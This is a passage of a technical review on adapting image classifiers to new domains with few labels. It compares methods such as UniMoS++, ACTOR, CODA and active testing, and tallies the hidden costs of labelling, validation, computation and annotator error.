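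GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the chat models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that ranking may no longer hold. *AdaLoop* (2026) includes some of the newer models but tests them on visual puzzles such as jigsaws and paper folding. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the ordinary puzzles and 80.6% of those outside the usual distribution. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. Even very strong models can evidently lose accuracy under a shift, though solving puzzles is a different task from naming the object in a sketch.

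Whether chat models or encoders do better on specialised images depends on the dataset. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025) compares them on Christian art. On one collection, chat models scored 82% to 90%, far ahead of CLIP and SigLIP. On another, drawn from Wikidata, most models scored between 45% and 60%, with SigLIP at the top of that range.

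### UniMoS++: labelling where image and text disagree

Li and colleagues designed UniMoS++ to address a weakness of CLIP. CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together, but image vectors and text vectors still occupy different regions of the feature space. Some information in an image vector has no counterpart in any caption, so classifying images by matching them to class names leaves that information unused.

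UniMoS++ keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains small linear layers on their output. Two of these layers split each image vector into a textual part and a visual part, and a penalty keeps the two parts at right angles to each other. UniMoS++ matches the textual part with class names in the usual way and scores the visual part with an ordinary classifier, which learns from labels and from clusters of target images. The final scores are a weighted average of the textual and visual scores.

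The method then compares the two top classes from each part. Here is an invented example:

| Image | Visual part, top two | Textual part, top two | What UniMoS++ does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | chair, couch | chair, table | Trusts the shared answer |
| B | shelf, file cabinet | file cabinet, shelf | Lets the weighted average decide |
| C | table, shelf | shelf, oven | Labels it only if budget is left over |
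| D | oven, radio | couch, bed | Labels it first |

Annotators label images like D, starting with those where the visual part has the smallest margin. On mini-DomainNet's shift from clip art to photographs, only 25% of predictions for images like D were correct. For images like B, averaging the two parts raised accuracy by 7.9 points over the visual part alone, so weighting the two parts well is more useful for those images than labelling them.

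That weight is another setting normally tuned with target labels. On Office-Home without target labels, an earlier version of the method scored 77.9%, 76.8% and 76.1% with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the visual part. UniMoS++ estimates the weight from the unlabelled target images and gets 78.0%.

It reaches 82.4% with labels for 5% of the target. The next table gives the results for each target domain, averaged over the three possible sources. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and LADA starts from ImageNet weights.

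| Target | CLIP, zero-shot | UniMoS++, no target labels | UniMoS++, 5% | LADA, 5% | UniMoS++, 10% | LADA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 71.7% | 75.9% | 80.0% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Clipart | 51.7% | 59.3% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 72.4% | 78.9% |
| Product | 81.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Real-World | 82.3% | 87.1% | 89.5% | 83.7% | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Average | 71.8% | 78.0% | 82.4% | 78.2% | 85.5% | 84.9% |

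UniMoS++ leads LADA by 4.2 points with 5% of labels but by only 0.6 with 10%. Most of the change comes from Clipart, where the second 5% of labels adds 11.4 points to LADA and 5.4 to UniMoS++. LADA retrains the whole backbone, so it can learn new features for clip art, while UniMoS++ can only recombine CLIP's existing features. The advantage from pretraining is largest when labels are few, and frozen encoders may limit accuracy as more labels are added.

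On VisDA, with about 231 labels per class, UniMoS++ gets 89.2% and DAPM-TT, which starts from ImageNet weights, gets 89.1%. On mini-DomainNet, with far fewer labels per class, UniMoS++ leads by 9.1 points.

Li and colleagues point out that UniMoS++ with 5% of the labels has a higher average accuracy than supervised training on the target domain, which averages 82.0%. Supervised training is weak on Art (74.5%), the smallest domain, but beats UniMoS++ by almost 11 points on Clipart.

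UniMoS++ takes little compute to train because its CLIP encoders are frozen, so CLIP processes each image only once. On one Office-Home shift, UniMoS++ trains 2.65 million parameters in 0.06 hours, while LADA trains 24 million in 0.35 hours.

### How much UniMoS++ gains from its choice of images

Li and colleagues also ran UniMoS++ with other ways of choosing the 5%. Random choice gave 79.7%, 2.7 points lower. EADA's free-energy rule, designed for networks with a single set of class scores, gave 81.0%.

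Labelling random images therefore adds only 1.7 points to the 78.0% that UniMoS++ reaches without target labels, and choosing which images to label adds another 2.7. Zheng and colleagues' strongest training method showed a similar pattern. When a model already classifies about four in five images correctly, most random labels only confirm its predictions.

The energy rule has the same problem to a lesser degree. On the shift from Art to Product, the model's accuracy was 19.5 points lower on the images UniMoS++ picked than on those the energy rule picked. Li and colleagues explain that free energy does not account for the difference between the two parts, so the rule often picks images that one part already classifies well.

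If Li and colleagues tested on the labelled images too, as is common on Office-Home, some of UniMoS++'s lead over random choice may not hold on new images. If the model got 25% of the chosen images right without their labels, as in the mini-DomainNet example, and all of them right with the labels, the labelled 5% would add 3.8 points to accuracy, against 1.1 for random images. That 2.7-point difference equals the whole lead. The real effect is probably smaller, because a few linear layers on frozen features are unlikely to fit every labelled image, but the lead on new images could still be well below 2.7 points.

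### Images unlike those on the web

CLIP's advantage disappears on some specialised images. Li and colleagues tested it on three WILDS datasets, alongside two models trained on the labelled source images without any target images. The table uses each dataset's usual metric, which is average accuracy for Camelyon17 but not for the other two.

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | CNN, standard training on the source | UniMoS++, trained on the source |
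|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 50.1 | 70.3 | 89.5 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 9.7 | 31.0 | 32.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 14.5 | 32.3 | 42.1 |

Camelyon17 has two classes, so 50.1% is no better than guessing. *AnchorScore* (2026) reports CLIP scores between 5.9% and 38.7% on one satellite and three medical datasets, with lower scores on the medical ones. These datasets have eight to ten classes, so the lowest score is worse than guessing.

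In the Camelyon17 row, UniMoS++ reaches 89.5% by adding only linear layers to CLIP's frozen image encoder. This suggests that the encoder's features already separate tumour from healthy tissue quite well, and that the problem is matching them to the class names. *Low-Data Supervised Adaptation Outperforms Prompting for Cloud Segmentation Under Domain Shift* (2026) similarly argues that the link between images and text may not transfer to satellite images even if the visual features stay useful. A few labels can help a lot in such a domain, because they only need to show which group of features belongs to which class.

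Doodles are harder because the features are weak there too. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a simple classifier on the frozen features of a plain ViT with 307 million parameters gets 43.5% on Quickdraw after training on labelled doodles. The much smaller AlexNet gets 68.0% when the whole network is trained on them. Without target labels, UniMoS++ raises average accuracy on Quickdraw to 25.0%, slightly below the 27.0% of a method that retrains an entire Swin transformer. For a domain this unusual, the backbone probably needs to be trained on the labels.

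### Labelling during deployment

A deployed classifier must classify each image as it arrives, but an expert's label may come later or not at all. Bang and colleagues designed ACTOR for this situation. The classifier must make its prediction for an image before it can request the label, which can only help with later images. It can request labels for up to 10% of the images, and CLIP stays frozen throughout.

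ACTOR handles each new image as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of CLIP's prediction. If it is low, keep the prediction.
2. If it is high, find the two most similar images among those already labelled.
3. If those two have the same label and their average cosine similarity to the new image is at least 0.85, answer with their label.
4. Otherwise, keep CLIP's prediction, request a label and store the image with its label once the label arrives.

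Once the budget is used up, ACTOR also uses the label of the single nearest image if that label is among the model's five most likely classes. The table gives results for CLIP's ViT-B/16. The ten datasets range from flowers and cars to textures and satellite images.

| Test images | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP with ACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten datasets | 61.9% | 70.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 44.3% | 80.6% |
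| ImageNet-Sketch | 44.1% | 50.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 75.4% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.8% | 59.7% |

The gain on EuroSAT is consistent with CLIP's image features separating the land types but not matching the text embeddings of their names. EuroSAT also has only ten classes, so labelling 10% of the images gives many labels per class. The same budget gives about five labels per class on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000 classes. Labels made little difference on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, where CLIP was already relatively accurate.

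These scores avoid the problem of testing on images with known labels because every prediction comes before its label. But since the baseline uses no labels, they combine the effects of having labels, choosing which images to label and the rule for reusing the labels. Bang and colleagues isolated the effect of the reuse rule by testing several rules with the same labels. On five datasets, a label-free adaptation method called TDA scored 65.3%. Copying the majority label of the five nearest labelled images raised this to 67.2%, and ACTOR's stricter rule raised it to 69.5%. The majority rule replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13.7% of its corrections, compared with 5.3% for ACTOR.

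Storing labels also worked better than training on them. With the same labels, two methods that tune the text prompts by gradient descent averaged 65.2% over 15 datasets, while ACTOR, which stores them, averaged 67.7%. This may be because a few labels arriving one at a time are not enough for stable training, whereas a stored image can't worsen predictions elsewhere.

Slow annotators reduce the benefit if the image stream is short. On a texture dataset with about 2,000 test images, a delay of 1,000 images between request and label lowered accuracy from about 46% to 42%. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet-Sketch, the same delay had almost no effect. Like uncertainty sampling, ACTOR does not select low-entropy images for labelling, so CLIP's confident mistakes remain.

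### Adding images from the open web

Another way to make up for having few labels is to add training images from the data the model was pretrained on. In *Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data*, Wang, Wang and Kong (2025) search the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image–text pairs, for the names of the task's classes. They download the matching images, remove those whose features are far from those of the class name, and train on the rest together with the human-labelled images.

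They start with one labelled image per class. In each of six rounds they add as many labels as there are classes, which brings the average to seven per class. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets of birds, aircraft, cars, food and pets, after tuning the prompts of an open version of CLIP.

| Rule for choosing images | Without web images | With web images |
|---|---|---|
| Core-set | 51.1% | 62.3% |
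| Entropy | 52.9% | 63.1% |
| BADGE | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Tail-first | not applicable | 63.5% |

The web images add between 7 and 11 points, far more than changing the selection rule does. They also nearly eliminate the differences between rules. Core-set selection trails BADGE by 5.0 points without the web images and by 0.9 with them. The extra images already cover the common classes and much of their variety, which is what coverage rules try to do when choosing images to label.

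Tail-first sampling, the method's own rule, finds the class with the fewest examples in the combined training set, which includes the web images. It then takes the unlabelled images that the model assigns to that class and picks the one with the highest entropy to label. Many of those predictions are wrong, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the misclassified images are useful hard examples. The rule beat BADGE by only 0.3 points over three runs, so it may not be better.

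None of the five datasets involves a domain shift, and all their classes are common in web images. Captioned images of hospital slides or faulty factory parts are rare online. The method also needs a model whose pretraining data is public, which rules out many strong models.

### Choosing the first images in medicine

Medical image collections often start with no labels and no source-trained model, so uncertainty scores are unavailable. A pretrained model can still turn the images into features, and a coverage rule can use these to choose a varied first batch. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *MedCAL-Bench*, using 14 pretrained models and seven selection rules on seven datasets, each with three budgets. Three of the datasets are for classification (skin lesions, breast ultrasound and chest X-rays), with budgets from 1% to 15%. The other four are for segmentation (marking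 the pixels of an organ or a lesion).

The pretrained model only helps choose the images. For classification, Zhu and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on each chosen set, so differences in accuracy come from the choice of images.

Random choice, averaged over five draws, was competitive on every dataset and beat some of the rules. No rule was best everywhere, but the best for classification was RepDiv, which adds images one at a time, favouring those that resemble many unlabelled images but differ from the ones already chosen. The choice of pretrained model made little difference for classification but a large one for segmentation, as these Dice scores show. They measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions and are averaged over all seven rules.

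| Model that supplied the features | Heart scans, 5% labelled | Spleen scans, 2% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 71.9% | 53.2% |
| DINO, ViT-B | 69.7% | 58.9% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G | 67.6% | 35.1% |
| MedCLIP, ViT | 74.4% | 52.5% |
| SAM 2.1 | 65.1% | 59.8% |

MedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and reports, gave the best features for the heart scans but some of the less useful ones for the spleen. Across the datasets as a whole, medical models did no better than general ones. Larger and newer models were not reliably better either. The largest version of DINOv2 did worst on the spleen, while the older, smaller DINO did well, and ResNet-18 beat several much larger models.

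Zhu and colleagues found that, with suitable features, six of the seven rules could beat random choice on every dataset. But they identified those features by comparing results on labelled test data, which a hospital choosing its first images to label wouldn't have.

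## Costs that accuracy tables leave out

Accuracy tables count one cost of adaptation, the target labels used for training. Anyone who adapts a classifier also pays for labels to tune and test it, for computation and engineering, and for the days the project spends waiting for annotators. Choosing the images is cheaper than labelling random ones only if

labels saved × price per label > extra cost of choosing

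The extra cost includes writing and running the selection code, waiting through several rounds, and buying any labels that only a chosen set needs.

### The price of a label

AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists what a customer can pay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker earns between $0.012 and $1.20 for classifying one image, depending on how long it takes. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* recommends several reviewers per item, so a reliable label costs several times as much. For example, three workers at $0.036 each cost about $0.11 per image.

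Experts cost far more. Emory University's *radiology image analyst fees* list a price of $3,000 for a project of 17 to 40 hours with complex analysis of more than 250 images, or $75 to $176 an hour. The work includes programming, so this is not the price of a diagnosis, and a radiologist or pathologist would probably charge more.

On DomainNet, labeling 2,000 images chosen by CLUE gives the same accuracy as labeling at most 2,800 images chosen at random. The table shows the cost of labeling each set, assuming that the same ratio would hold for images that need an expert to label them.

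| Who labels | Price per image | 2,000 chosen | 2,800 random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers at $0.036 | $0.11 | $216 | $302 | $86 |
| Three crowd workers at $1.20 | $3.60 | $7,200 | $10,080 | $2,880 |
| Analyst, one minute at $75 an hour | $1.25 | $2,500 | $3,500 | $1,000 |
| Analyst, five minutes at $176 an hour | $14.71 | $29,400 | $41,200 | $11,800 |

If setting up the selection costs as much as one of Emory's $3,000 projects and the selection saves 800 labels, which is the upper estimate, a label has to cost at least $3.75 to break even. Only the last row has a label price that high. The $86 saved in the first row would pay for about an hour of the analyst's time at best. A team that reuses its code on many tasks can spread the set-up cost, but saving fewer than 800 labels would raise the break-even price.

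Crowd labels are not always an option. AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* tells customers to confirm that their data contain no personal information, which excludes any scan that could identify a patient. When a customer's own staff do the labelling, the customer pays AWS $0.08 per example as well as the staff's wages.

### Labels for tuning and testing

LAMDA's protocol holds out 10% of each dataset for validation, and its 10% labelling budget does not include these images. *Combating Label Distribution Shift for Active Domain Adaptation* does not say which domain they come from, but it defines the budget as a share of the "target train set" and calls the full set of test images on Office-Home "trainval". Both terms suggest that the team split the target images too. If so, adapting to Office-Home's Clipart domain takes about 393 labels for training and 437 for validation,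 which together make up 19% of the domain.

Labels used for validation might have been more useful in training. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* recommends training on target labels wherever they exist. In tests by Sun and colleagues, LADA's accuracy on Office-Home rose from 80.0% to 84.2% when the share of labeled target images increased from 5% to 10%.

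Prabhu and colleagues call a large target validation set unrealistic, so they tuned CLUE's temperature on only 1% of the target data, 482 labelled images. They suggest that tuning on one shift may be enough for a whole benchmark. Someone with a single target domain has no other shift to tune on and would have to pay for validation labels or accept the default setting.

Testing needs labels as well. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) points out that a company is unlikely to deploy a model without some estimate of its accuracy on the target. With *n* random test labels and an accuracy of *a*, the 95% margin of error is about

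1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

When accuracy is 80%, a test set of 100 labels gives a margin of error of 8 points. At the roughly 47% accuracy in the DomainNet example, a margin of 2 points takes about 2,400 test labels, more than CLUE used for training. Counting such a test set for both methods brings the totals to 4,400 and 5,200 labels and reduces the saving from 29% to 15%.

Random selection may not need a separate test set. Five-fold cross-validation trains on four-fifths of the random labels, tests on the rest, and repeats until every label has been used for testing. The 2,800 random labels would then be enough to estimate accuracy with a margin of error of about 2 points, using 1,600 fewer labels than CLUE and its test set. This requires five extra training runs and slightly underestimates accuracy, because each run has fewer labels. Actively selected images can't replace a test set in this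 way because they are usually harder than average, so accuracy on them would be misleading.

### Measuring accuracy with fewer labels

Active testing applies the idea of active learning to the test set. The model stays fixed, and the aim is to estimate its error from as few labels as possible. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, do this with a second model, the surrogate, which predicts the true labels of the test images. For accuracy, the procedure works like this:

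1. Train the surrogate separately from the model under test, so that the two don't make the same mistakes.
2. For each unlabelled test image, take the surrogate's probability for the class that the tested model predicted. If the model predicted "mug" and the surrogate gives "mug" 0.7, the expected error is 0.3.
3. Average the expected errors over all the test images.
4. Label the image on which the surrogate is most uncertain in a way that affects this average, retrain the surrogate from time to time, and repeat.

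In the main experiment, which has an extreme domain shift, Kossen and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 handwritten digits with every 7 removed, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that included 7s. Over 100 runs, the surrogate's estimate had a lower squared error than an estimate from the same number of random test labels. It also beat an older active method that labels images in proportion to their expected loss and reweights the results. That method's estimate sometimes jumped when a labelled image was ambiguous or had a wrong label.

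Picking images only by their expected loss meant that almost all the labelled images were 7s, and the surrogate then stopped improving on the other digits.

Without a shift, when networks were trained on 40,000 images and tested on similar ones, the surrogate estimated the loss better with no test labels than the older method did with up to 50. Under the shift, a surrogate that was never retrained on target labels did badly at every budget. An active tester facing a new domain therefore still has to obtain labels and retrain the surrogate repeatedly. Kossen and colleagues report the benefit as lower error at a given budget, which does not directly show how many labels the method saves.

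### Picking a model with fewer labels

Finding the best of several trained models takes fewer labels than measuring how accurate it is. In experiments by Musgrave and colleagues, choosing a model with no target labels lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method that uses a few labels and gets much of its information from where the models disagree.

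For each image, CODA adds up the class probabilities from all the candidate models and uses the class with the highest total as a provisional label. It compares each model's predictions with these labels to make a first estimate of the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class when a given class is correct. From these matrices, CODA calculates the probability that each model is the most accurate. It then selects the image whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, updates the matrices with that label, and repeats. Labelling an image that every model classifies alike rarely helps, because the label would raise or lower all their estimated accuracies together.

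Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models. It found a model within 1% of the best model's accuracy with fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 labels on over 80%. They report that it reduced the number of labels needed by up to 70% or more compared with the previous best method.

Twelve of the tasks are the domain shifts in mini-DomainNet. Each has 200 candidate models, from ten unsupervised adaptation methods with 20 checkpoints each. The table shows how many points of accuracy one would lose by using the currently favoured model instead of the best one, averaged over the first 100 labels.

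| Task | Random labels | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings to photographs | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Clip art to sketches | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Photographs to clip art | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Sketches to clip art | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Average of all 12 mini-DomainNet shifts | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| iWildCam | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| FMoW | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

CODA did better than labelling randomly chosen examples on 11 of the 12 shifts, though only narrowly on the shift from photographs to clip art. Across all 26 tasks, it did worse than random selection on four, including Camelyon17. Kay and colleagues traced two of these failures, both on text, to unequal class sizes combined with models biased towards one class. Users can't be sure in advance whether CODA will do worse than random selection on their task.

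Even so, 25 to 100 labels is a small number compared with LAMDA's 10% budget. But CODA can only choose among already trained models, and Kay and colleagues leave open how to divide a budget between training, choosing and testing a model.

### Computation, waiting and engineering

The next table shows how many minutes each rule takes to choose one round of images. Three teams measured these times on different machines.

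| Rule | Clip art to sketches, Prabhu and colleagues | Clip art to sketches, Hwang and colleagues | VisDA, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.8 | not run | not run |
| AADA | 2.3 | not run | 1.0 |
| Core-set | 2.8 | not run | not run |
| BADGE | 16.3 | not run | 1.3 |
| CLUE | 16.2 | 43.9 | 12.2 |
| LADA's rule | not run | not run | 1.8 |
| TQS | not run | 0.9 | not run |
| LAMDA | not run | 2.4 | not run |
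| S³VAADA | not run | 487 | not run |

CLUE forms one cluster for each image to be labeled, so it slows down as rounds get larger. Hwang and colleagues chose about twice as many sketches per round as Prabhu and colleagues, which explains part of the difference between their times for CLUE. BADGE slows down as classes are added, because its vectors have a block of numbers for each class. On VisDA, with 12 classes, it takes little more than a minute.

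Training usually takes longer than choosing which images to label. On VisDA, Sun and colleagues measured 1,137 seconds for one epoch of fine-tuning, so ten epochs take a little over three hours. Five rounds of CLUE add about an hour, and five rounds of LADA's rule add nine minutes. When experts label the images, an extra hour on one graphics processor is a minor expense. S³VAADA is an exception. It takes eight hours a round, and it needed more memory than Hwang and colleagues had for the VisDA and full DomainNet tests.

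Waiting for people to label images can take much longer. If an expert needs a minute per image, a round of 500 labels takes a full working day, and the network can retrain and choose the next batch overnight. Ten rounds then take two working weeks. Adding experts doesn't shorten this below ten days, because each new batch has to wait for the overnight retraining. Ten experts could label the same number of randomly chosen images in one day, because all the images can be handed out at once.

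Larger batches reduce the delay, and CLUE still did well with batches of 2,500. MHPL and transport weights can select all their samples in one round, which removes the delay, but then no selection can draw on earlier labels.

Engineering time is harder to estimate, and published code does not eliminate it. Hwang and colleagues started from the official code for TQS, CLUE and S³VAADA, but still had to change CLUE's backbone and add parts missing from the TQS code to make it match the paper. Someone with a new dataset would have to do similar work, with no published score to check the result against.

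### Wrong labels on hard images

Benchmarks use the dataset's labels as the annotators' answers, but real annotators make mistakes, and sampling strategies tend to pick the images on which mistakes are likely. Prabhu and colleagues saw that the handwritten digits chosen by entropy looked difficult even to humans. Sun and colleagues also had trouble telling the classes apart by eye in the images that LADA's rule favoured on the shift from Product to Art.

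*Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise* traces label errors mainly to crowd workers without expertise and to experts labelling complex data, as in medicine, so paying for an expert does not remove the problem. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) adds that neural networks tend to memorise wrong labels, which lowers their accuracy. With 2,000 labels for DomainNet's 345 classes, a class averages about six examples, so one wrong label affects about a sixth of them.

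This could cancel the saving. In a hypothetical case where annotators mislabel 5% of random images and 15% of chosen ones, the 2,800 random labels include 140 errors and the 2,000 chosen ones include 300. The random set then has 960 more correct labels than the chosen set, compared with 800 more if every label were correct.

Having several people label each image reduces errors but costs more. If three annotators each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Mistakes on hard images are probably not independent, since the same misleading feature can fool everyone. If chosen images need three votes each and random ones need only one, 2,000 chosen images require 6,000 payments, compared with 2,800 for the 2,800 random images they replace. The chosen images cost no more than the random ones only if they need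 at most 1.4 votes each on average.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* describes majority voting as impractical in fields with few experts, and less effective where their knowledge varies. It proposes spending part of the labelling budget on relabelling some images, and reports that this gives faster convergence and higher accuracy. It also notes that active learning with noisy annotators has received very little attention. The evidence under domain shift is even weaker, since entropy sampling's poor results on DomainNet may have causes other than wrong labels.

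### Reusing the labels with another model

Labels often stay in use after the model used to select the images has been replaced. A team that picked images with a ResNet-50, for example, may later want to train a vision transformer on them. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) calls a selected set reusable if a different model, averaged over many runs, learns more from it than from a random set of the same size. Reuse can fail because the set favours examples that helped the first model and may lack those the second model needs, whereas a random set favours neither model.

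Most experiments on whether a training set chosen by one model works for others use text. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) describes the standard design, in which one model chooses a training set, every other model trains on it, and a random set serves as the baseline. *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms* (2021) applied this design to four very different networks that sort user requests by intent, and compared the order in which entropy sampling selects examples for labeling with an optimal order for the same network. The optimal orders transferred better to the other networks, so poor transfer seems to come from the usual selection rules rather than from active selection itself.

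*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that actively selected data generally transferred reasonably well between pretrained transformer language models. Transfer worked better when the two models would have chosen similar examples in a similar order. In the 2021 results, however, the optimal orders for different networks had fewer examples in common than the entropy orders did, yet transferred better. Low overlap may be a useful warning sign for ordinary selection rules, but good transfer may not require high overlap.

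In *MedCAL-Bench*, pretrained models chose the images and a separate ResNet-18 learned from them, which is indirect evidence that image labels can be reused across models. The selection rules favored coverage, and a varied set probably suits more models than one concentrated near a single network's decision boundaries. Switching from a ResNet to a CLIP-type backbone is a larger change. An image near the decision boundary of a network trained on photographs may be easy for CLIP, in which case its label would add little.

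### Labels written by models

Multimodal models can label images for the cost of computation, with no waiting between labelling rounds. Whether they can replace annotators depends on the target domain. SigLIP 2 classifies nearly all ImageNet-R renditions correctly, but CLIP fails on doodles and tissue slides. Machine labels are therefore least reliable in specialised domains, where human labels cost most. Chat models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but a high score on photographs is weak evidence of accuracy in an unusual domain.

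Human labels can also be wrong, as Kisel and colleagues found in ImageNet. A disagreement between a person and a model is a reason to check the image again, regardless of which one costs less to use.

Average accuracy also overstates how well a model labels the images selected for annotation. On one mini-DomainNet shift, UniMoS++ was right on only 25% of the images it would send to annotators first. Asking the same model again, or a similar one, would probably produce the same mistakes, because models make systematic errors. When a class name has two meanings, a model can mislabel the whole class, and those errors harm training more than the same number of scattered errors.

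It makes sense to let a model label the images it handles well and pay people to label the rest, but finding out which ones it handles well takes some human labels. Human labels for a hundred random images would show whether a model is right about 80% or 50% of the time on the new domain, but not which classes it gets wrong. If several models are available, CODA could compare them as labellers, since it needs only their predictions.
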